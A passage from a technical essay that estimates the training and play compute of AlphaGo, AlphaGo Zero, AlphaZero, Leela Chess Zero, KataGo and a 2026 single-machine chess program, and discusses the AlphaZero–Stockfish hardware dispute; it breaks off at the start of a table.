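Crazy Stone, the strongest of the older programs, was rated 1929. AlphaGo was rated higher even without playouts, but removing them lowered its rating by 713 points, more than removing the value network did. The value network was therefore not yet good enough in 2015 to replace playouts.

Silver, Huang and colleagues trained two policy networks for AlphaGo, one on human moves and a stronger one improved through self-play. AlphaGo played better when the weaker, human-trained network guided its search, presumably because people choose a wider range of promising moves.

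### Stronger play on fewer chips

More hardware helped the first AlphaGo only moderately. At two seconds per move, the distributed version with 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs was 250 points stronger than the single machine, for more than 20 times the hardware. Going from 176 to 280 GPUs added another 28 points. The later versions improved much more while using fewer chips, as the ratings in Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, show:

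| Version | Main result | Play hardware | Elo at 5 seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 online against top professionals, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 89–11 against Master, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5185 |

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, put the processors' rated power at over 40,000 watts for the Fan version and about 10,000 for the Lee version. They credit the efficiency gains to better hardware and, more recently, better algorithms. The hardware improved with the move from GPUs to TPUs, while the drop from 48 TPUs to four came mostly from better software. AlphaGo Zero was still running on first-generation TPUs in tests that DeepMind (2018) reported, so it did not depend on newer chips.

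Part of this software gain came from the network's design. AlphaGo Zero used a residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past groups of layers and make very deep networks easier to train. It also computed move probabilities and evaluations in a single network, which saved computation. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained four designs on the same self-play games and played them against each other with equal thinking time. The residual design added more than 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks added about 600 more.

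The ratings are less reliable near the top of the table. Versions of AlphaGo played mostly against each other and against other programs, which may have exaggerated the rating gaps between them, as with Stockfish. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation to tie the scale to human players. Master's 60 wins show that it was far stronger than the professionals, but not how much stronger. The 1,119-point gap between the Lee and Master versions may therefore be too large, but the later versions were undoubtedly stronger than AlphaGo Lee. The three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, also on four TPUs, beat it 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match.

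### Learning from people, then from search

DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo in three stages, each on 50 GPUs:

| Stage | Training data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network learns human moves | 28.4 million positions from games by strong players on KGS | about 3 weeks |
| Policy network plays itself | 1.28 million games | 1 day |
| Value network learns who won | over 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game | 1 week |

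The third stage needed so many games because positions from the same game are nearly identical and share one result. A value network trained on complete human games memorised the outcomes and did much worse on games it had not seen.

In the second stage, the network trained by self-play without search. It chose each move directly, and training then made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the human-trained one. Still without search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a 2-dan program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. But this is a crude way to learn, because it judges every move of a long game by the final result, which discourages the loser's good moves and reinforces the winner's mistakes.

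AlphaGo Zero used the search itself as the teacher. It started from random play, and for every move of a self-play game it ran 1,600 simulations. If the network gave a move a probability of 20% but the search spent 60% of its simulations on it, training pushed the network's figure towards 60%. The network thus learned to predict the conclusion of its own search, and the improved network made the next search stronger. Training minimised

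loss = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

plus a small term that keeps the network's weights from growing too large. Here *z* is the result of the game (+1 or −1), *v* is the network's evaluation, *p* is its probability for each move, and *π* is that move's share of the simulations. The sum runs over all moves. AlphaGo Lee had taken a step in this direction, since its value network learned from fast games that AlphaGo played with search.

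There were two runs:

| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | about 3 days | about 40 days |
| Size of network | 20 blocks | 40 blocks |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Positions used to adjust the network | 1.4 billion | 6.3 billion |

In its shorter training run, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-play version was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Master used almost the same algorithm but started from human games, and it still became superhuman. Self-play made human data unnecessary but required a lot of computing.

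### Estimating the training compute

DeepMind did not publish the number of operations, but its description of the network is detailed enough to count them. Nearly all the work in the long run's network takes place in 78 similar layers. Each layer computes 256 values at each of the board's 361 points, and each value depends on a 3 × 3 neighbourhood of 256 earlier values. With a multiplication and an addition counted separately, one evaluation takes

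78 × 361 × 256 × (9 × 256) × 2 ≈ 33 billion FLOP.

The number of moves per game is also missing. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) assumes 211, which gives

29 million games × 211 moves × 1,600 simulations × 33 billion FLOP ≈ 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Adjusting the network's weights took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/500 of the compute used to generate the games. The short run comes to about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP, a twelfth of the long one. These totals are proportional to game length and assume that every simulation required a new evaluation.

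OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gives a lower figure. It estimates that AlphaGo Zero used more than 300,000 times the training compute of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. AlexNet took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, so AlphaGo Zero took at least 1,700, or 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI counted operations where it could and otherwise multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed and the training time, usually assuming that GPUs achieved 33% of that speed. It did not show its calculation for AlphaGo Zero, but it aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three, so its figure is compatible with the direct count.

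Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) also places the run above 10^23 FLOP. The organisation's guide, *Estimation*, recommends counting operations over estimating compute from hardware, because the hardware method requires assuming a utilisation rate, typically 30% to 50% for large runs.

The number of chips used for AlphaGo Zero is disputed. Each self-play move took about 0.4 seconds, so a single player would have needed some 13 years to play the short run's games. Finishing them in three days would have taken around 1,600 players in parallel. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* assumes that each player was a machine with four TPUs, for a total of 6,380 chips. *AlphaGo Zero: an analysis* (2017) assumes slightly longer games and one TPU per player, which gives 2,000 chips. It reports that Aja Huang, an AlphaGo developer, confirmed this number. An estimate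 of total operations doesn't depend on the number of chips, but an estimate of the cost in money does. At the March 2018 rental price of $6.50 per TPU-hour, 6,380 chips would have cost about $3 million for the short run and $35 million for the long one. With 2,000 chips, the long run would have cost about $11 million. DeepMind's own cost was probably lower in either case, because the rental price includes Google's profit.

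### Why the runs stood above the trend

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Rahman and colleagues report that these models used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model, and that nobody published another model of similar scale until 2020. No later game-playing program in their data reached that scale.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, explain this mainly by money. They see AlphaGo as the start of a separate group of very large runs by companies willing to spend far more than earlier developers, although they chose the group by eye and are not confident that it is distinct. OpenAI's analysis adds a technical reason. Before 2016, using more chips for one training run soon brought diminishing returns, because the chips had to coordinate their updates to the network.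 Self-play games are independent, so thousands of machines can play them at once, and by the operation count these games made up nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's compute. Self-play also produces its own training data, so the supply of human games did not limit the size of the run.

These unusual runs distorted forecasts. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, with AlphaGo Zero near the end of the trend line. Three more years at that rate would have raised the record about 1,500-fold. But Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Estimates for AlphaGo Zero differ by more than a factor of 1.5, so the two runs may have been about equal. With data up to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found that compute doubled every 5.7 months across all the systems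 they studied.

Language models have since been trained with far more compute than AlphaGo Zero. In July 2026 Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1,500 to 3,300 times AlphaGo Zero's compute. The newest models have probably used more, since Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier models grows about fivefold a year.

### From play compute to training compute

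AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero divided their compute between training and play very differently. Training AlphaGo took about 1,450 GPU-days, which the 176 GPUs it used against Fan Hui could have supplied in eight days. Generating the games for the value network may have added to this, but probably not enough to change the comparison. The four-TPU machine that AlphaGo Zero played on would have needed about 160 years to carry out its long training run, or 40 years if the figure of 0.4 seconds per self-play move refers to a single chip. DeepMind chose to train for that long, although the version from the short run, which used a twelfth of the compute, already beat AlphaGo Lee in every game. Later programs such as KataGo needed much less compute to train.

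Much of the playing strength now came from the network rather than from search. In the five-second tournament, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues included a version of AlphaGo Zero that played the network's highest-probability move without searching. It used a single 33-billion-FLOP evaluation per move and was rated 3055, while the first AlphaGo's policy network had reached 1517 without search. The searchless AlphaGo Zero was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, so it should have scored about 37% against that program, which ran on 176 GPUs.

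Search still added 2,130 Elo points. At the speed of the self-play machines, five seconds allowed roughly 10,000 evaluations with the large network, so each tenfold increase in play compute added about 530 points. Thompson and colleagues had found a gain of 246 points per tenfold increase for Go programs over the years. Training had made a small amount of search enough for professional-level Go, and each additional simulation now added more strength.

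## AlphaZero, Stockfish and the dispute over equal hardware

In December 2017, less than two months after publishing AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind applied nearly the same method to chess. Its new program, AlphaZero, started from random play, learned only from games against itself and beat Stockfish, which had won the leading computer championship a year earlier. Chess programmers disputed the result, partly because the two programs ran on such different chips that their computing power was hard to compare.

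DeepMind adapted the Go algorithm in a few ways. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, while AlphaZero estimated the expected score, because chess games can end in a draw. Rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value, so AlphaGo Zero got eight training examples from each position. AlphaZero did not use this method, because chess pawns move in only one direction. It also updated a single network continuously, whereas AlphaGo Zero replaced its network only after a new one had won 55% of their games.

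### Four hours on 5,000 chips

In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues reported that 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated the self-play games and 64 second-generation TPUs trained the network. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the final version, lists 16 training TPUs instead of 64. Google mounted four second-generation chips on each board, so the 64 may be a count of chips and the 16 a count of boards. In both versions, the reported training for chess took 700,000 steps and nine hours.

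In test games with one second per move, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after 300,000 training steps, or about four hours. Training was this fast only because thousands of chips worked at once. Daylen Yang, a contributor to Stockfish, told Scientific American that AlphaZero could learn chess knowledge automatically, "at least if you have Google's 5,000 TPUs".

### Training compute with and without self-play

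Epoch AI lists AlphaZero's training compute as 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP and its hardware as 5,064 chips. These two figures are inconsistent. If 5,064 chips had done that much work in nine hours, each would have averaged about 0.7 trillion operations per second, less than 1% of Google's 92 trillion rating for the first-generation TPU.

The figure does fit the training TPUs alone. A four-chip board of the second generation was rated at 180 trillion FLOP per second. With 64 such boards running for nine hours (32,400 seconds) at 30% of that speed, the total is

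64 × 180 trillion × 32,400 × 0.3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP.

Epoch AI's table does not show its calculation, but this is probably close to it. If the 64 TPUs were single chips, the result would be a quarter as large, or 2.8 × 10^19.

Counting operations gives nearly the same answer for the training TPUs. The Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero* page describes the network. It has about 40 layers like those of AlphaGo Zero's network, but for 64 squares instead of 361 points. One evaluation therefore takes

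40 × 64 × 256 × (9 × 256) × 2 ≈ 3.0 billion FLOP,

about an eleventh of what AlphaGo Zero's larger network needed. Adjusting the weights takes about three times as much work per position as evaluating it, and each of the 700,000 steps used 4,096 positions. The adjustments therefore took about 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

The self-play games took far more. DeepMind reports 44 million games, with 800 simulations and 40 milliseconds for each move, but not the length of a game. The chip time provides an estimate. Over nine hours, 5,000 TPUs supply 162 million chip-seconds, or 3.7 per game, which is enough for 92 moves if one chip produces each move. The total is then

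44 million games × 92 moves × 800 simulations × 3.0 billion FLOP ≈ 10^22 FLOP.

Two checks support the assumption of one chip per move. The assumption implies 20,000 evaluations per second per chip, so four chips would make 80,000, exactly the speed the preprint reports for AlphaZero's four-TPU machine. It also implies that the chips ran at about 65% of their rated speed, which is high but possible.

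| What the estimate covers | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the network, by counting operations | 2.6 × 10^19 |
| Epoch AI's listed figure | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| Self-play games, by counting operations | 10^22 |

Including self-play thus raises Epoch AI's figure about 90-fold. Ordinary uncertainty would not explain a difference this large, since even Epoch AI's most speculative estimates have a 90% range of about a factor of 31 either way. The type of arithmetic does not explain it either. The first-generation TPU was built for integer operations, but Epoch AI's guide counts these without adjustment where a model relied on them.

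AlphaGo Zero's entry in the same table has the same problem. It is now 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which matches the compute used to adjust the program's weights and is about 1/500 of the total including self-play. By the table's figures, GPT-3 took nearly 480 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.5 times. The table also lists less training compute for AlphaGo Zero than for AlphaGo Lee, the much weaker program it replaced.

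Self-play belongs in the total compute needed to reach a given strength from nothing, because AlphaZero's training games did not exist until the TPUs played them. With self-play included, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. One argument for leaving it out is that nobody counts the human effort behind a database of master games when a network trains on it, and a developer who already had AlphaZero's games could train another network on them with little compute.

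DeepMind also trained a version of AlphaZero for Go, which won 61% of its games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* estimates that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level with an eighth of the training compute. That factor is uncertain because DeepMind's reported training time for Go rose from 34 hours in the preprint to 13 days in the final paper.

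### Fewer positions, more operations

The final paper reports that AlphaZero examined 60,000 chess positions per second during play and Stockfish 60 million. The preprint had given 80,000 and 70 million. According to *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, ChessBase's review of the final paper, the figures changed because the preprint measured the speeds from the starting position, while the final paper averaged them over whole games.

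Stockfish did far less work on each position than AlphaZero. It ran on 44 processor cores at 2.2 GHz, for a total of 97 billion clock cycles per second, or about 1,600 per position. A core might carry out one to three instructions per cycle, so each position took perhaps 1,600 to 5,000 instructions. AlphaZero spent about 3 billion operations on each position. Each second, it examined a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish but performed roughly 600 to 1,900 times as many operations.

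This comparison overstates the resources AlphaZero used, because a TPU is designed for huge numbers of simple multiplications at once and can do little else. Stockfish could not use one. AlphaZero could have run on Stockfish's 44 cores, but their theoretical maximum is about 3 trillion FLOP per second, enough for only 1,000 evaluations per second, so it would have lost at least 98% of its speed.

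AlphaZero could play well while searching so few positions because its network directed the search towards promising moves, using the same PUCT rule as AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues also think that tree search suits neural networks better than alpha-beta search. A network's evaluation of a position is sometimes badly wrong. Alpha-beta search takes the best score at every level, so it tends to pick out positions that the network overrates, while Monte Carlo tree search averages many evaluations.

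If 30 positions are equally good and the network's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of the scores will typically be off by about 0.02, but the highest will be about 0.2 too high. This explanation fitted the evidence in 2017, when no alpha-beta program with a neural network could compete with the best handcrafted ones. It cannot hold in general, because Stockfish later adopted a small neural network and kept its alpha-beta search.

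### The 2017 match

In the preprint's 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, with a 95% interval of about 70 to 135. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs. Its opponent, Stockfish 8, was released in 2016 and had 64 threads, a 1 GB transposition table and exactly one minute per move.

Critics objected to nearly all of Stockfish's settings. chess24 lists three complaints: too little memory, an unusual number of cores, and a fixed time per move. Stockfish normally spends longer on difficult moves and saves time on easy ones, but the fixed time made that part of its programming useless. It also played without an opening book, and newer development versions were already stronger.

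Simple arithmetic supports the complaint about memory. At ten bytes per position, 1 GB holds about 100 million positions. Stockfish was examining 70 million per second, so it could have filled the table in under two seconds and then had to overwrite older results for the rest of the minute. The table was far too small for a machine of that speed. This calculation does not show how many Elo points Stockfish lost as a result, because not every position needs its own entry and Stockfish tries to keep the most useful ones.

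### The 2018 rematch

For the final paper, DeepMind played a much longer match and copied Stockfish's settings from the 2016 final of TCEC, the Top Chess Engine Championship.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's transposition table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
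| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's lead in Elo | 100 | 52 |

The larger table would take about a minute to fill, and Stockfish could also look up perfect play in endgames with up to six pieces. In a game of 60 moves, each side now had more than three minutes per move on average. Stockfish could divide this time as it liked, while AlphaZero used a twentieth of its remaining time on each move.

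AlphaZero still won clearly, but its lead was about half as large. ChessBase called the result roughly the same as before and reported +104 Elo, but 574.5 points out of 1,000 correspond to a lead of 52 Elo, with a 95% interval of about 44 to 60. Two likely reasons for the smaller lead are better settings for Stockfish and longer thinking time, which makes play stronger and so leads to more draws, and draws shrink Elo differences.

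To test the remaining objections to Stockfish's settings, DeepMind ran further matches against a development version from January 2018 and a variant with a strong opening book. AlphaZero won these, as well as matches that began from common human openings or from the positions used in the 2016 TCEC final. After these tests, memory, time control, version and opening book could no longer explain AlphaZero's success.

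In a further test, AlphaZero had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and still outscored it. With each program on its own machine, AlphaZero therefore needed less than a tenth of the time to play as well as Stockfish, and it needed to search less than a ten-thousandth as many positions. It had no advantage in operations, because even with a tenth of the time it performed roughly 60 to 190 times as many as Stockfish.

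The same test shows that extra time added little strength at this level. Cutting AlphaZero's time tenfold did not erase its 52-point Elo lead, so each halving lowered its rating by less than 16 points on average. In shogi, where draws are rarer, AlphaZero won 91% of its games against the champion program Elmo with equal time and still won 46% with a hundredth of Elmo's time.

Two objections remained. The first was that DeepMind had run all the tests itself and had not released the program. In the forum discussion *Alphazero news* (2018), Daniel Shawul wrote that it would be better to release the code and networks, since many people would not accept in-house tests "with supposedly fair conditions". A member of the DeepMind team replied that AlphaZero was closely tied to Google's internal systems and that the published pseudo-code was detailed enough for others to replicate it. DeepMind published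 210 of the 1,000 games. The second objection was that AlphaZero's four TPUs and Stockfish's 44 processor cores were not equal hardware, a difference that changing Stockfish's settings could not remove.

### Leela Chess Zero and the championships

Programmers outside DeepMind replicated AlphaZero's method in a chess program that anyone could run against Stockfish. Gian-Carlo Pascutto had written Leela Zero, an open-source Go program, to reproduce AlphaGo Zero. In early 2018 Gary Linscott, a major contributor to Stockfish, adapted it to chess. The new program, Leela Chess Zero, used Stockfish's code for generating legal moves but learned to play from games against itself, which volunteers ran on their own graphics cards.

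The engine championships TCEC and Chess.com's Computer Chess Championship run conventional engines on a server with many processor cores and engines with large neural networks on graphics cards (GPUs). The organisers choose both machines, so in effect they decide how much GPU power is equivalent to a given number of processor cores. In 2018, DeepMind likewise ran each program on the type of hardware its developers had designed it for.

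TCEC ends each season with a match of 100 games between the two best programs. In the finals of 2019, Stockfish ran on a 44-core server like the one in DeepMind's rematch, and Leela ran on two Nvidia cards, an RTX 2080 Ti and an RTX 2080. The results were very close:

| TCEC final | Winner | Score | Lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Stockfish | 50.5–49.5 | 3 |
| May 2019 | Leela | 53.5–46.5 | 24 |
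| April 2020 | Leela | 52.5–47.5 | 17 |
| July 2020 | Stockfish | 53.5–46.5 | 24 |

With so many draws, a match of this length has a margin of error of roughly 30 points either way, so none of these results shows which program was stronger, even on the chosen machines. The choice of machines also mattered, because one or two doublings of Stockfish's compute could have cancelled Leela's lead in May 2019. Stockfish 8 gained about 30 points per doubling on a fast desktop and probably less on a server. Stockfish went on to win every TCEC final from July 2020 to the end of 2024, most of them after adopting neural evaluation.

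Some programmers think that hardware hardly matters. Chess for All Ages' *Engine Scaling* (2021) reports a forum discussion that followed a hardware upgrade at Chess.com's championship. One commenter had found that engines keep the same ranking on much smaller machines. Another expected the extra cores to produce mainly more draws, because an engine can efficiently use only a limited number of cores. They may be right when every engine gets a proportionally larger or smaller machine, but their comments are little evidence of what happens when GPUs become faster and CPUs do not.

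The same post reports that Stockfish 12 was no stronger with eight cores than with one on the CCRL rating list. Some commenters blamed the test, and others suspected that engines with neural evaluation benefit less from additional cores. If the second explanation is right, giving Stockfish more cores to balance a stronger GPU would have little effect on the match result.

### What equal hardware can mean

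Google did not sell its TPUs, so they had no market price to compare with that of Stockfish's processors. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) write in *AlphaZero*, a summary of the final paper, that a first-generation TPU evaluates positions about as fast as an Nvidia Titan V, a graphics card that anyone could buy, although the two designs are not directly comparable. The table therefore compares four Titan Vs with Stockfish's two 22-core Xeon processors, using the manufacturers' list prices and specifications. It also shows how many cores Stockfish would have needed to match the four cards, and how much the extra cores might have raised its rating at 15 to 30 points per doubling.

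| Measure | Two Xeons | Four Titan Vs | Cores needed for equality | Gain for Stockfish in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $8,200 | $12,000 | 64 | 8–16 |
| Rated power | 290 W | 1,000 W | 150 | 27–54 |
| Transistors | 14 billion | 84 billion | 260 | 38–77 |

At equal prices, AlphaZero would have kept most of its 52-point lead. At equal power it might have kept half of it or none, and with equal numbers of transistors Stockfish might have been ahead. These estimates are rough and assume that extra cores help as much as extra time, which favours Stockfish. However, the table leaves out the 44 processor cores in AlphaZero's machine, which would raise the price ratio from about 1.5 to 2.5.

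The actual TPUs also used less power than the graphics cards would have. DeepMind put the power use of AlphaGo Lee's 48 TPUs at about 10,000 watts, which works out to some 830 watts for four. Comparing chips of the same age would favour AlphaZero further, because Google had been using the first-generation TPU since 2015, while the Xeons came out in 2016. Newer chips therefore don't explain AlphaZero's win. Its TPUs were specialised for the arithmetic its network needed, much as Deep Blue's chips were specialised for chess.

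Leela's testers often avoid hardware specifications altogether and compare search speeds. Their "Leela ratio" takes the conditions of DeepMind's preprint as its standard. AlphaZero examined one position for every 875 that Stockfish examined, so

Leela ratio = 875 × Leela's positions per second / Stockfish's positions per second.

If Leela examines 40,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million, the ratio is 0.5, meaning that Leela's speed relative to Stockfish's is half what AlphaZero's was. The ratio is easy to measure on any pair of machines and makes their results easier to compare with DeepMind's. But using it assumes, without justification, that DeepMind's choice of hardware was fair. The standard would also have been 1,000 instead of 875 if it had been based on the speeds in the final paper.

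The ratio also depends on the programs themselves. If Leela's developers double the size of its network, it examines half as many positions per second, and restoring the ratio requires twice as much GPU power. A test at a fixed ratio therefore gives the larger network more compute and cannot show whether it would play better than the smaller one on the same hardware. Both programs' speeds have changed since 2018, as Leela moved to transformer networks and Stockfish to neural evaluation, so a ratio of 1 no longer represents the same balance of hardware as in DeepMind's match.

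## Cheaper self-play training, from KataGo to the single-machine runs of 2026

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so the best-documented baseline for the compute used in Go self-play training comes from a replication by Facebook researchers. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) followed AlphaZero's published method and chose their own values for the settings DeepMind had left out. Their program played its training games on 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs, with 1,600 simulations per move, while eight more GPUs trained the network. It played around 20 million games in 16 days.

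An earlier prototype had beaten four of the world's top 30 professionals 20–0, including Shin Jin-seo, who later won the two-stone match against KataGo. The prototype ran about 80,000 simulations per move on a single GPU, and the professionals had no time limit. The final network was about 150 Elo points stronger.

That network came from day 13 or 14 of the run, so it took about 74 GPU-years to train. KataGo, which David Wu wrote at the trading firm Jane Street, reached the same strength with 1.4 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a 19-day run from random play on at most 28 GPUs of the same model. KataGo then won 246 of 400 games against ELF with equal thinking time, a lead of 81 Elo points. Wu also compared the two runs by number of network evaluations, weighting larger networks more heavily, and again found a roughly 50-fold difference.

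### What KataGo changed

A self-play game gives the network hundreds of examples of good moves but only one result, so the network has little data for learning to estimate who will win. Shallower searches would produce more games and improve that estimate. But the network's move probabilities improve only if the search is deep enough to find something the network missed. KataGo therefore runs a full search on a random quarter of turns and a fast one on the rest, and trains only on the fully searched positions.

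For most of the run, the limits were 1,000 positions on about a quarter of turns and 200 on the rest. An average turn therefore took at most 0.25 × 1,000 + 0.75 × 200 = 400 positions. Compared with full searches on every turn, the same compute produced about 2.5 times as many games, with only 37.5% fewer training positions. Wu also tried fixed limits from 100 to 600, all of which worked less well.

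The second change makes the search explore unlikely moves more thoroughly. AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, so that it sometimes tries moves the network rates as unlikely. But if such a move looks bad at first, the search drops it, even though it may be good. Once KataGo has tried a move, it gives the move at least √(2*PN*) playouts, where *P* is the move's probability after the noise and *N* is the total number of playouts so far. A move with a probability of 1% gets at least 4 of the first 800 playouts. Most of these moves are bad, and AlphaZero's method would train the network to copy the wasted playouts, so KataGo subtracts them from the training target unless the search found the move to be worthwhile.

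KataGo's network also pools information across the board. Its ordinary layers use only a small neighbourhood of each point, so information takes many layers to cross the board. In several places, the network computes the average and maximum of its features over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. This helps with a ko, a position in which the players could recapture a single stone from each other forever if the rules didn't make them move elsewhere first. The local fight therefore depends on threats that may be on the far side of the board.

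KataGo also learns more from each game because its network is trained to predict the opponent's reply, the final score and the owner of every point on the board. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership error is largest in that corner, whereas the result alone could be due to any mistake in the game.

Finally, KataGo receives some Go knowledge as input, such as the number of liberties of each group and whether a ladder works. A ladder is a chase across the board in which every move threatens to capture. Tian and colleagues found that their network learned ladders slowly and never fully mastered them.

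Wu measured how much these changes helped by leaving them out one at a time in training runs of about two days. The version with all of them reached an Elo rating of 1329 on a scale specific to this experiment.

| Left out | Elo | Training needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of full and fast searches | 1242 | 1.37 times |
| Forced playouts and pruning | 1276 | 1.25 times |
| Pooling across the board | 1153 | 1.60 times |
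| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1255 | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1139 | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and small optimisations | 1168 | 1.55 times |

The six factors multiply to 9.1. Ownership, score and the Go-specific inputs contribute a factor of 2.6, and the methods that need no knowledge of Go contribute 3.6. But Wu argues that the ownership idea should also help beyond Go, wherever a result is made up of smaller parts that a network can predict separately. He also suspects that 9.1 is too low, since several methods were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended.

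### Why the headline factor is 50

Part of the remaining difference comes from network size. KataGo started with 6 blocks of layers and moved up to 10, 15 and finally 20, the size that ELF used throughout. By Wu's compute formula, the smallest network needed about 4% as much compute per evaluation as the largest. Generating all the training positions with the largest network would have taken about 1.7 times as much compute.

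ELF was also a compute-heavy baseline. It played about 17 million games before it reached its best network, while AlphaGo Zero's three-day run played 4.9 million with a network of the same size and the same number of simulations per move. Tian and colleagues consider the two programs arguably comparable in strength, although no game results link them. If the programs are comparable, KataGo used about 14 times less compute than DeepMind's own run. That is close to 9.1 × 1.7, or 15, but the factors are so rough that the agreement is partly luck.

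One evaluation of the 20-block network takes about 17 billion FLOP, counted the same way as for AlphaGo Zero. If ELF's games averaged 211 moves and a fifth of the simulations needed no new evaluation, ELF used about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to reach its best network. KataGo would then have used a fiftieth of that, or about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

### KataGo's strength and its current state

Most of KataGo's training compute went into the last few hundred Elo points. The table lists the strongest network of each size, searching 1,600 positions per move, with Wu's rough description of its strength. The GPU-days are calculated from his account of the hardware.

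| Network | Finished on day | GPU-days so far | Elo relative to ELF | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks | 0.75 | 15 | −1,276 | strong or top amateur |
| 10 blocks | 1.75 | 35 | −850 | strong professional |
| 15 blocks | 7.5 | 190 | −329 | superhuman |
| 20 blocks | 19 | 510 | +76 | superhuman |

Later KataGo networks play at about the level of a weak professional with no search and become superhuman above roughly 128 playouts per move, except against opponents who know how to exploit their blind spots. The 2019 results are consistent with the 128-playout figure. The 20-block network was 926 Elo points stronger than the 10-block one, and KataGo's website estimates that each doubling of speed adds 150 to 250 points. At that rate, the 20-block network would need only about 20 to 120 playouts to match the 10-block network, which played at a professional level with 1,600 playouts.

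KataGo's developers have since used much of the compute they saved to make the program stronger. Volunteers took over the self-play in November 2020 and have contributed 106 million games, about 25 times as many as the 2019 run produced. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, training KataGo's newest networks at the time took over 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days, more than half of what ELF needed.

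In July 2026 KataGo added support for transformers, networks in which every point on the board can draw information from every other point within a single layer. The developers describe them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. Self-play began switching to transformers in August, and the strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer. Its rating comes from games with equal numbers of playouts, which favours slower networks. In September the developers reported that training problems were probably still limiting the transformers.

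### Chess on one machine

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess program trained from random weights on one machine with eight Nvidia RTX 4070 SUPER gaming graphics cards. The run took 2.5 days and cost $43.20 in rent, and the program played 3.25 million games. The final network has 6.3 million parameters.

Braun measured its strength against Stockfish 13, limited to a fixed number of positions per move. The ratings for these limits come from a published chart.

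| Searches per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

The largest budget should take less than five seconds per move on one card. At that budget, the program scored 53% against Stockfish limited to 200,000 positions per move, whose rating on the chart is 3,230. Each match had 100 games, which gives a margin of error of about 50 points. The rating scale adds uncertainty, because two different Stockfish limits gave the program ratings 128 points apart at 100 searches. The program played no rated people, so its rating of 3,251 does not mean that it is 400 points stronger than Kasparov was.

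The training compute follows from the size of the network, which has 28 main layers with 160 values per square:

28 × 64 × 160 × (9 × 160) × 2 ≈ 0.83 billion FLOP per evaluation.

The first 59% of the training steps used a smaller network that needed about 0.45 billion operations per simulation, so the average was around 0.6 billion. Braun estimates that self-play took 100 billion simulations, assuming 500 new ones per position. That makes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, and adjusting the weights added about 1.5 × 10^18. In separate tests the machine ran 500,000 to 740,000 simulations per second. At those speeds, the whole run would have taken 110 to 160 billion simulations, so the total could be as high as 10^20 FLOP. Most of these operations were 8-bit integer arithmetic. The final network ran about 39% faster with it than with 16-bit arithmetic.

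Several promising ideas did not help:

| Idea | Result |
|---|---|
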